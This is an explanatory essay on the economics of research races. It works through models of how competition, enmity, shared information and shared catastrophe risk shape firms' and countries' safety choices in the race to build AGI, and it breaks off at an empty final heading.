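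Even a firm without rivals can prefer risk. Grossman and Shapiro (1986), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, studied a firm that doesn't know how much progress its project will need. They found that such a firm always prefers a riskier project to a safe one with the same expected difficulty. One advantage is that the firm can spend more if early work goes well and less if it goes badly.

### Gambling at a rival's expense

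Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether two competing firms would choose the projects a social planner wants. In their model, neither firm is averse to risk, and both choose at the same time. The winner receives the full value of its result to society, and the loser gets nothing. Riskier projects have the same average result as safer ones but cost more.

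In their example, one firm's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. The other firm can choose the same kind of project or one whose result can fall anywhere between 3 and 6. The table gives the average payoffs before costs.

| | Narrow project (4 to 5) | Wide project (3 to 6) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm making the choice** | 2.33 | 2.61 | +0.28 |
| **Its rival** | 2.33 | 2.28 | −0.06 |
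| **Society (the best result)** | 4.67 | 4.89 | +0.22 |

Society gains from the wide project, but the firm gains more, because it takes some of its gain from its rival. If the wide project cost an extra 0.25, the firm would still choose it, even though society's gain of 0.22 would be less than the extra cost. If the two projects cost the same, the firm and the planner would both choose the wide one.

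Against the wide project, the rival still wins half the time, but its wins are worth less. A result of 5, which would always beat the narrow project, now loses a third of the time. In return, the rival wins a third of the time with a 4, which would otherwise always lose. Because a better result earns a bigger reward, the rival loses more at 5 than it gains at 4.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that firms take too much risk if very good results are not too rare, meaning that a result 1 percent better must be less than 1 percent less likely. Otherwise firms can take too little risk. Suppose a rival has a long shot that yields 3.5 nine times out of ten and 5.5 the rest of the time. The narrow project always beats a result of 3.5, but the wide one loses to it a sixth of the time. Choosing the wide project would lower the firm's average payoff by 0.39 but raise society's average best result by 0.04,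 so the firm chooses the narrow project when a planner would prefer the wide one.

In *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) also analysed a winner-take-all patent contest, in which firms choose their research projects once, at the same time. They found that the gap between the risk firms choose and the risk that would be best for society depends on whether results are skewed towards rare successes or rare failures.

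De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, considered a patent race in which risk affects when the invention arrives. If each invention is as likely to be early as to be late by the same amount, competing firms never take less risk than is best for society and may take more. This result contradicted an earlier analysis by Dasgupta and Stiglitz. The reason may be similar to the one in Dasgupta and Maskin's example, since an early invention is worth more than a late one.

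### Who gets the benefits of success

Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model of product innovation, competing firms take too little risk. He attributes this to the gap between research's value to the firm and its value to society, which varies from case to case.

Dasgupta and Maskin rule out any such difference by assuming that the winner receives everything its result is worth. Suppose instead that, in their example, the winner keeps half of the value and its customers get the rest. The wide project then gains the firm only 0.14, while society still gains 0.22. If the project cost an extra 0.20, the firm would turn it down even though society would benefit. In this example, the firm takes too little risk whenever the winner keeps less than 80 percent of the value.

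The loser's payoff also affects risk-taking. If the two firms together capture all the value but the loser can imitate the winner, taking risks to be first becomes less attractive. The firm takes less risk than society would want once the loser's share of that value exceeds one sixth.

AI developers are unlikely to capture the full value of their discoveries, because some of it goes to customers and to rivals who copy them. A race between developers could therefore lead them to pursue too few harmless projects with a low chance of success, even if it also leads them to skip too many safety tests.

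### Too many teams with the same idea

A long shot is most useful to society if it can succeed when other projects fail. If ten teams developing batteries all rely on the same idea and it doesn't work, having ten teams is no better than having one.

Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. For example, suppose two equal firms can use the same method, which has a 50 percent chance of working for both and otherwise works for neither. If it works, each firm is equally likely to be first, so each wins 25 percent of the time. One of them could switch to an unrelated method with a 30 percent chance of success.

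| | Both use the 50% method | One switches to the 30% method |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the switching firm wins** | 25% | 22.5% |
| **Chance that its rival wins** | 25% | 42.5% |
| **Chance that at least one succeeds** | 50% | 65% |

A planner would want one firm to switch, but neither has a reason to, because the benefit would go to its rival.

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found that neither firms nor society cares about similarity between projects for its own sake. This is compatible with Dasgupta and Maskin's model, where the conflict arises only if a different project costs more or is less likely to work. If a firm could choose a different project without giving anything up, both the firm and society would want it to do so.

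More competition can still make research more varied. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that more intense competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Even with more competition, an industry can still have less variety than a planner would choose.

Firms can also crowd into the same problems. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) found that competing firms put too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns. Suppose two teams can each solve either a problem worth 100 or one worth 40. If both choose the more valuable problem, each has an even chance of being first and expects 50, so neither would gain by switching to the problem worth 40. Society gets 100, but it would get 140 if the teams worked on different problems.

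### When the laggard gambles

A firm that is behind has a stronger reason to choose a different method. Suppose one of the two firms is a step ahead and each success moves a firm forward one step. If the laggard uses the same method as the leader, they succeed or fail together and the laggard never catches up. If the laggard uses the 30 percent method, it catches up whenever it succeeds and the leader fails, which happens 15 percent of the time. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows that the laggard may choose a less promising path because it differs from the leader's. The leader's advantage then tends to grow, because the leader has kept the better method.

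Real races usually continue after one success or failure. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, studied a race with no fixed end in which each firm repeatedly chooses between a safe and a risky technology. He found conditions under which the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard chooses the risky one.

Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, let firms continuously adjust how much the lead varies, but not how it moves on average. In the 2004 version, the firms earn money throughout the race according to who is ahead and by how much, and there is a limit to how much a firm can earn or lose this way. A firm far behind can therefore gain much more from a big swing in the lead than it can lose, and the reverse is true for a firm far ahead. Anderson and Cabral find that patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when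 far enough behind.

They also give a condition under which both firms take risks. This can't happen if one firm's gain is always the other's loss, because more risk can't then benefit both. But suppose two tied firms earn 3 each because they keep undercutting each other's prices, while a firm with a clear lead earns 10 and its rival nothing. Both would prefer a coin flip for the lead to staying tied, since it would earn each of them 5 on average.

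The usual pattern may not hold if risk-taking also changes the average speed of research, as skipping safety tests to save time does. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) extends Anderson and Cabral's model to cover this case and lets firms drop out at any time. In the extended model, firms' choices depend heavily on how much progress the risky option brings on average, compared with the safe one.

### What design and software contests show

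Competition can encourage original work up to a point. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2020) studied commercial logo design contests and measured originality from the content of the designs. As competition intensified, designers became more likely to try original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier entries. But when competition was heavy, they stopped investing in new work.

Both effects can arise in a simple example. Suppose a designer has already entered a good logo in a contest with a $300 prize. Trying a completely new idea would take $50 worth of time and have an even chance of producing a better logo than the first. All the rivals have equally good entries and are also trying new ideas.

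| Number of rivals | Chance of winning without a new idea | Chance with a new idea | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | $75 |
| 3 | 3% | 25% | $66 |
| 9 | Almost 0% | 10% | $30 |

Without rivals, the designer has no reason to try something new. With one or three rivals, the new idea is worth trying, but with nine it isn't, because even a better design would probably lose.

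Whether more entrants improve the winning result depends on how predictable the problem is. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 software contests and found that additional competitors reduced everyone's incentive to work but made it more likely that at least one would find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more for predictable problems, while the extra chance of an exceptional solution mattered more for uncertain ones. An earlier version, *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, describes the contestants as elite developers on TopCoder.

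Adding contestants raises the best result more when outcomes are more uncertain. If results follow a bell curve, going from ten contestants to twenty raises the best result by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Suppose the added competition also lowers everyone's average by 4 points because they work less. The best result still improves by about 6 points if the standard deviation is 30, but it gets about 3 points worse if the standard deviation is 3.

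These findings support open contests for difficult problems, as long as a failed attempt wastes only the contestant's time. Evidence from structural biology is more relevant to AI safety testing, because it is about how carefully researchers work when they fear that someone else will finish first.

### How racing affects the quality of research

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In their model, a scientist with a promising project must decide how long to work on it before publishing. More time, m, improves the quality of the work, Q(m), but gives a rival more opportunity to publish first. Let P be the project's potential value and π the chance of being first. If the first team receives a fraction a of the project's value and the second a smaller fraction b, the scientist's expected reward is

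P · Q(m) · [π·a + (1 − π)·b],

with a discount for delay. Because P multiplies everything else, a more valuable project doesn't directly change the best time to publish. But it attracts more rivals, which gives everyone a reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their least careful work on the most important projects.

Hill and Stein tested this prediction on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public repository. They kept only the first structure released for each protein or group of similar proteins. To measure a project's potential, they predicted its citations from facts scientists could have known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured quality by combining the level of detail in the experimental data, how well the proposed structure fitted those data, and the number of implausible angles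 in the structure.

They then compared projects near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th percentile). Among university and company scientists, the projects near the top:

- were about 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, compared with a rate of around 6 percent for those near the bottom;
- took about two and a half months less between collecting the data and depositing the structure, a reduction of 11 percent;
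- scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

Adjusting for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to study, reduced the quality gap by only about 10 percent. Hill and Stein also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists choose famous problems. The more important projects were still about 0.5 standard deviations lower in quality, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

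The most informative comparison involves structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups have less reason to race, and only 19 percent of their structures led to a publication, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. Over the same increase in a protein's potential, the quality of structures fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in these groups and by about 0.65 among other scientists. If the decline in the genomics groups reflects every cause except racing, then racing accounts for roughly 60 percent of the decline among other scientists. The genomics groups also spent slightly longer on important proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them.

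Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they believed competition was strong. The survey recorded only what researchers said they would do, but their answers support the explanation that racing itself causes the lower quality.

Teams rush even though losing is far from disastrous. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations. In a 2023 draft, they reported that these teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. A race doesn't have to be winner-take-all to make people less careful, so AI developers might skip tests even if the runner-up could expect a good income.

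Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality in structural biology by solving the same structures again. That usually required a new experiment, which cost about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing teams had rushed.

### When failure harms outsiders

The case for long shots assumes that people can discard a bad result. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the worst possible result is zero. Suppose instead that the wide project in their example had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that caused outsiders harm worth 1,000. The expected harm would be 1, more than four times the 0.22 that society gains from the better results. The firm would still gain 0.28 from the wide project, so it would choose that project unless it had to pay for the harm.

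Adding teams also looks less attractive if any of them could cause a catastrophe. If each team has a 1 percent chance of causing one, going from ten teams to twenty raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 10 percent to about 18 percent. A losing team adds as much to that risk as the winner does, even if nobody uses its invention.

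## When does a developer gain by accepting a higher chance of catastrophe?

Cutting safety work can give a developer a better chance of winning, but it also makes a catastrophe more likely. Against a careful rival, the developer gains on average if

(extra chance of winning) × (gap between winning and losing) > added expected loss.

The added expected loss is the increase in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by what the developer would lose in a catastrophe, including the prize. Harm to other people counts only if the developer cares about it or has to pay for it.

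The Manhattan Project faced a choice of this kind. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the oceans. He decided to stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. Suppose the bomb raised the chance of winning the war by 30 percentage points. The risk would be worth taking unless destroying the Earth was more than 100,000 times as bad as losing the war instead of winning it. Polborn suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate of the risk, because bomb designers later miscalculated an early hydrogen bomb test, which had two and a half times the expected yield. At 1 percent, the risk would be worth taking only if destroying the Earth was no more than 30 times as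 bad as losing the war.

### Two labs and a shared catastrophe

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing. Each lab runs either a careful project or a fast one. A fast project beats a careful one 80 percent of the time, and two projects of the same kind are equally likely to win. Only the winning project can cause a catastrophe, with a probability of 2 percent if it is careful and 10 percent if it is fast. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each lab also loses L. The table shows one lab's expected prize, with the probability of catastrophe in brackets.

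| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 49 (2%) | 19.6 (8.4%) |
| **Lab is fast** | 72 (8.4%) | 45 (10%) |

The lab's full payoff is the expected prize minus L times the catastrophe probability. If the rival is careful, going fast adds 30 percentage points to the lab's chance of winning. A careful win is worth 98 on average, so the added chance is worth 29.4. Going fast also adds an expected loss of 6.4 in prize value plus 0.064 × L, so the lab gains by going fast if L is below about 359.

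If the rival is fast, its dangerous project will probably win anyway, so being careful does little to prevent a catastrophe. Going fast raises the expected prize by 25.4 and the catastrophe probability by only 1.6 percentage points. The developer therefore gains by going fast as long as L, its loss from a catastrophe, is below about 1,588.

When L is below 359, each lab goes fast whatever the other does. When L is above 1,588, both are careful. In between, each lab does best by copying its rival, so there are two equilibria, one with both labs careful and one with both fast. Whatever L is, both labs would prefer both being careful to both going fast, because each would then have a higher expected prize and a lower probability of catastrophe.

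In the middle range, a lab's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. If L is 500, the lab should be careful only if it puts that chance at 66 percent or more. If L is 1,000, the threshold falls to 19 percent.

Game theorists call the situation below 359 a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by defecting even though both would be better off cooperating. The middle range is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that people often mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma when they discuss AI. In its model, two sides choose whether to build a very powerful AI or pause. If one side pauses, the other gains by building only if

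(1 − p) × W > p × D,

where p is the catastrophe probability, W is the value of winning and D is the cost of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium once p exceeds 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough.

In that model, both sides building remains an equilibrium unless catastrophe is certain, because pausing does not make the rival's project safer. A pause therefore requires each side to be confident that the other will also pause.

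Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two countries that choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. A racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses and still wins causes none. For equally capable countries in a winner-take-all race with little luck, their formulas imply that:

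- both countries race if a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning;
- both racing and both pausing are equilibria if it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value;
- both pause if it costs more.

The corresponding limits for the two labs are 3.6 and 15.9 times the prize. They are higher mainly because a fast lab raises the chance of catastrophe by only 8 percentage points when it wins, compared with 15 for a racing country.

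A leader may pause while the laggard races, so a cautious leader doesn't guarantee a safe race. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good. By the same formulas, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

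Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause could be in both countries' interests if they see a catastrophe as harmful enough. But a 2026 model from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. As Roussel and colleagues note, that model also includes the returns countries earn before anyone reaches the final goal. Those returns can make faster development worthwhile even for a country that is unlikely to win.

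### When teams can choose any level of safety

The two labs could choose only between careful and fast, but in the model Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013, each team picks any safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

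In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The prize gap is therefore e, which they call "enmity". A team doesn't mind who succeeds if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, two things happen:

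- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Any winner succeeds with probability s, and success is worth e more to the winner than to the others, so this is worth ε·s·e/μ.
- Its project becomes more dangerous by ε. This matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives

s = μ / (e·n),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the disaster probability is 50 percent. With three teams it is 67 percent. Each team is now less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own cut, but the cut improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

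A higher μ makes differences in capability matter more relative to shortcuts. If μ is 2 and e is still 1, teams take full precautions when there are two of them, but with three teams the probability of disaster is 33 percent. When μ is close to zero, teams gain so much from shortcuts that none of them takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where shortcuts bring little advantage.

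When teams have no information, halving enmity has the same effect as doubling μ. Enmity may be well below 1 if teams have similar goals. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* points out that a team may prefer a rival's success to an accident by either side, and so may decide that extra speed isn't worth the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology, merging or agreeing on common aims. Sharing the prize would have a similar effect.

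### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Learning about capabilities can lead teams to take more risk. First suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It then chooses

s = x / (e·n − e + 1),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams and enmity of 1, the safety level is half the team's capability. If μ is 1, even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, the same as when nobody knows anything, and every weaker team chooses less. A weak team rarely wins, so its shortcuts rarely cost it anything. Because weak teams cut more safety than strong ones, the scores end up closer together, which gives strong teams a reason to cut safety too.

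Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities. The outcome then depends on Δ, the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. To win, the second team would have to set its safety level below the leader's by more than Δ. It gains by doing this if the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, where e is enmity. With enmity of 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 therefore can't set its safety level above 0.3 without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. If the two teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions.

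The table gives the disaster probability for two teams under different assumptions about what they know.

| | Nobody's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 2, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but sharing information can help teams that already know their own strength. In the last row, enmity is low enough that even a modest lead makes full precautions possible.

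The effect of extra teams also changes when each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 10 and e is 1, the probability of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks when μ is this high, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers today can at least compare one another's released models, so the other two cases are probably more realistic.

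In all three cases, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, and defines a race as decisive if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. The table shows what the model implies when two countries know that they are equally capable and each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster.

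| Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Each country's safety level | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 73% | 0.2 | 80% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are safer when countries' progress is public than when it is private, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Public information leads countries that are far apart to compete less, but it leads countries that are close to cut safety drastically, especially when a small lead is enough to win. Whether developers should tell each other about their progress therefore depends on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning.

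### What if the loser's project is also dangerous?

The examples so far assume that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. This makes sense if the first powerful AI prevents anyone else from building another, but otherwise a losing project could be dangerous too.

If each lab's project can cause a catastrophe on its own, whether or not it wins, the probability of catastrophe when both go fast is 19 percent instead of 10. However, being careful is now more useful against a fast rival, because it removes most of the lab's own contribution to the danger. Each lab therefore goes fast whatever its rival does if L is below about 288, and is careful whatever its rival does if L is above about 318. There are now two equilibria only in the narrow range between these values.

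Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. Safety is then more of a public good, so each country has a reason to rely on the other to provide it. For example, if the danger depended on the average of two equally capable countries' safety levels, each would choose a level half as high as it would if only the winner's mattered.

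In Polborn's model, every developer produces a usable system and the least careful one determines the catastrophe probability. A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All developers therefore choose the same level of care, and the one that wants the prize most limits how high that level can be. If everyone else takes no precautions, a developer has no reason to take any either, so taking no precautions is always an equilibrium.

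Polborn finds that catastrophe is most likely with two competing developers, provided that neither these nor any additional developers value winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. In one numerical example, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the value of winning, and 1 percent less restraint improves a developer's odds of winning by about 3 percent. The probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then 6.7 percent with two developers and 6.1 percent with three.

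With ten developers, Polborn's formula gives 2.6 percent. This appears to be too low, because the formula rules out only gains from a small reduction in restraint, and at 2.6 percent a developer would gain from a large one. The lowest level at which no developer gains from any change is about 3.4 percent, so extra developers still reduce the danger, but by less than Polborn calculated.

The two models give different results for how the number of competitors affects risk-taking because they assume different things about the loser's project. In Armstrong and colleagues' model without information, a losing team's shortcuts do no harm, and a team with many rivals will probably lose. In Polborn's, a reckless developer faces the full danger it creates even if it loses, and when it has many rivals, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to make it the winner.

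### Does safety work always slow a developer down?

A small gain in speed can be enough to make a lab cut safety work. If the two labs lost only the prize in a catastrophe, a lab would gain by going fast if a fast project beat a careful one more than about 54 percent of the time. With L at 300, the fast project would have to win more than 74 percent of the time. If safety work saved time overall, as some tests may, neither lab would have a reason to cut it.

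The simple models also assume that developers choose their level of safety only once. In a real race, they can adjust it as they learn about their rivals, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms choose their speed at every moment. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer race, a country might pause at first, then resume once further safety work is less valuable than the chance to get ahead.

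### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

Developers also have limited money, computing power and staff. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide these resources between speed and safety. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

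When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. In a simplified example, equal firms compete for a prize of 100, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed. The probability of catastrophe is proportional to the fraction of its budget that the winner spent on speed, and reaches 50 percent if the winner spent everything on speed. A catastrophe destroys the prize and also costs every firm 300.

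| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Catastrophe probability | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff if one firm stops racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 11% | 11 | −33 |
| 3 | 29% | 14% | −14 | −43 |
| 5 | 33% | 17% | −33 | −50 |

The last column gives a firm's payoff if it stops while its rivals carry on as before. Spending 1 percent more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5 percent when there are two firms and about 0.8 percent when there are five, because each firm then accounts for less of the industry's total spending. The extra danger from a firm's own project matters only if that firm wins, so extra rivals strengthen the incentive to go faster more than they strengthen the deterrent.

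With three or more firms, every firm in the example would be better off if nobody built AGI. Each still races because a firm that stopped would give up any chance of the prize and still face the risk from its rivals' projects. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In this example, the critical size falls between two and three firms, but that result depends on the numbers chosen, so it doesn't indicate how many AI companies would be too many.

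Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending heavily on it. They may also believe their own company is safer than its rivals, which would be a different reason to race.

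In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms with more resources can spend more on both speed and safety, and a catastrophe becomes less likely. Above that number, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests that policymakers could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

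A firm may also gain by committing to a slower, safer approach, if its rivals believe the commitment. Suppose one of the two firms in the example commits to spending only 10 percent of its budget on speed. Its rival's best response is to cut its own share from 22 to 16 percent, and the catastrophe probability falls from 11 to 7 percent. The committed firm's chance of winning drops from 50 to 38 percent, but its expected payoff rises from 11 to 16.

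A commitment doesn't always make rivals more careful. For the two labs that could choose only between careful and fast, it works if L is between 359 and 1,588. Below 359, a lab that promised to be careful would give its rival an 80 percent chance of winning by going fast. A rule that bound both labs would avoid this problem and benefit both. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that AI companies that call for regulation may be acting out of self-interest.

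Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a government-backed project that puts safety before speed. They find that it can improve the outcome in some circumstances, even though adding a competitor would normally make the race more dangerous. It can do so because AGI may then come from a safer developer and private firms may respond by becoming more cautious.

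## Does a catastrophe that would hit every developer make them careful?

In most of the models so far, a more damaging catastrophe makes developers more careful. Tan instead finds that in a race to deploy AGI, a loss that both players would share has no effect on when they deploy, however large it is. Fudenberg and Koh find that a shared danger can lead two firms that care only about profit to slow down, and that a high enough danger rules out racing at all times. The two models make different assumptions about what a player achieves by holding back.

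### How a shared loss drops out of the decision

In Tan's model, two players can each deploy an AGI worth V, and the game ends when one of them does. Deploying costs I. With probability s, the safety level, the system works as intended and the first player collects its value. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the second player gets nothing from a success, the expected payoffs are:

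- Deploying first: s·V − (1 − s)·D − I
- Being second: −(1 − s)·D

A player is indifferent when these are equal. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − s)·D, is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. That leaves s·V = I, or

V = I / s.

Each player wants to be first if AGI is worth more than this threshold, which does not depend on D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose deploying costs 10 and the safety level is 0.8. The table shows how much AGI must be worth for three conditions to hold.

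| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | A player would rather be first than second | The first player expects to gain | The two players together expect to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 2,000 | 12.5 | 512.5 | 1,012.5 |

If the loss is 200 and AGI is worth 50, the player that deploys first expects to lose 10. It deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 40 if its rival went first. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens, here 12.5 to 62.5, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region, because it raises the value at which the first player to deploy expects to break even, without changing the value at which the players start to race.

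Only the size of the catastrophe cancels out. A more likely catastrophe still delays deployment a little, because the first player is less likely to collect the prize. Lowering the safety level from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise the value of AGI at which each player wants to be first from 12.5 to 25.

Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not launch a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so its payoff from waiting is about zero, and a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike. In the AGI race, a player that waits is just as exposed to its rival's mistakes as to its own.

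The loss also no longer cancels out if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own safety level at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, going second means an expected loss of 60 instead of 40, so it gains an extra 20 by going first. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". It exceeds the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy even a system that was worth nothing, and a worse catastrophe would make it more eager to deploy. A player that put its rival's safety level at 0.9 would instead wait until AGI was worth 37.5. Tan therefore predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, and could speed it up if each player thinks it is the safer one.

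### Penalties and prize sharing in Tan's model

A penalty that only the deploying player pays does not cancel out. Tan calculates that the penalty must be twice the loss to each player, or 400 in the example, to delay deployment until the two players together would gain from it. Since nobody could collect a fine after an extinction, the developer would post the money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate.

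The formula doesn't quite match that proposal, because the penalty applies in the formula only when the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20 percent of the time. If a developer forfeited the money whenever it skipped certification, 80 would be enough. Tan accepts that no company or country could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but points out that a smaller sum would still delay deployment. The required sum is also more realistic for severe but survivable disasters.

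Sharing the prize also delays deployment. If the second player receives a share k of AGI's value, each player wants to be first once that value exceeds

I / ((1 − 2k)·s).

For the players to delay deployment until it would benefit them jointly, the second player's share must be 44 percent when the loss is 200 and 49 percent when it is 2,000. With an equal split, neither player would ever deploy first, because the first player would bear the cost of deploying and receive no more than the other.

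### What if the rival would wait?

Tan compares being first with being second, which assumes that somebody will deploy. The next table adds the case where nobody deploys and both players get zero. It keeps the loss at 200 and the value of AGI at 50, and assumes that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Player waits** | 0 | −40 |
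| **Player deploys** | −10 | −25 |

If the rival deploys, trying to deploy too raises the player's payoff by 15, whatever the size of the catastrophe. But if the rival waits, deploying turns a payoff of zero into a loss of 10. With a catastrophe ten times as bad, the loss would be 370. The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt: it has an equilibrium where both players wait and another where both deploy. If AGI is worth between 62.5 and 112.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because deploying is the better choice even when the rival waits. Above 112.5, the players do better in a race than if nobody deployed.

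Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same pattern in a model of two countries. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated programme, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm. Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. Accelerating then gains it 24 on average, before subtracting the harm. If the harm is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 24, neither gains by accelerating first, so both can stay on the baseline programme. But however large the harm, once one country accelerates, the other suffers it either way and does better to accelerate too.

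Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, and that players already in a race should expect their rival to accelerate. Waiting may also not last. If AGI's value keeps rising, it will eventually pass 62.5, and the rival will then deploy even if it has nothing to fear. A player that expects this would do better to deploy just before. The rival, expecting that, would deploy earlier still, and the same reasoning applies at every value down to 12.5. In a game that ends with a single deployment, waiting is therefore stable only if the players do not expect AGI's value to pass 62.5 while it is still dangerous, or if something prevents them from deploying.

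### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

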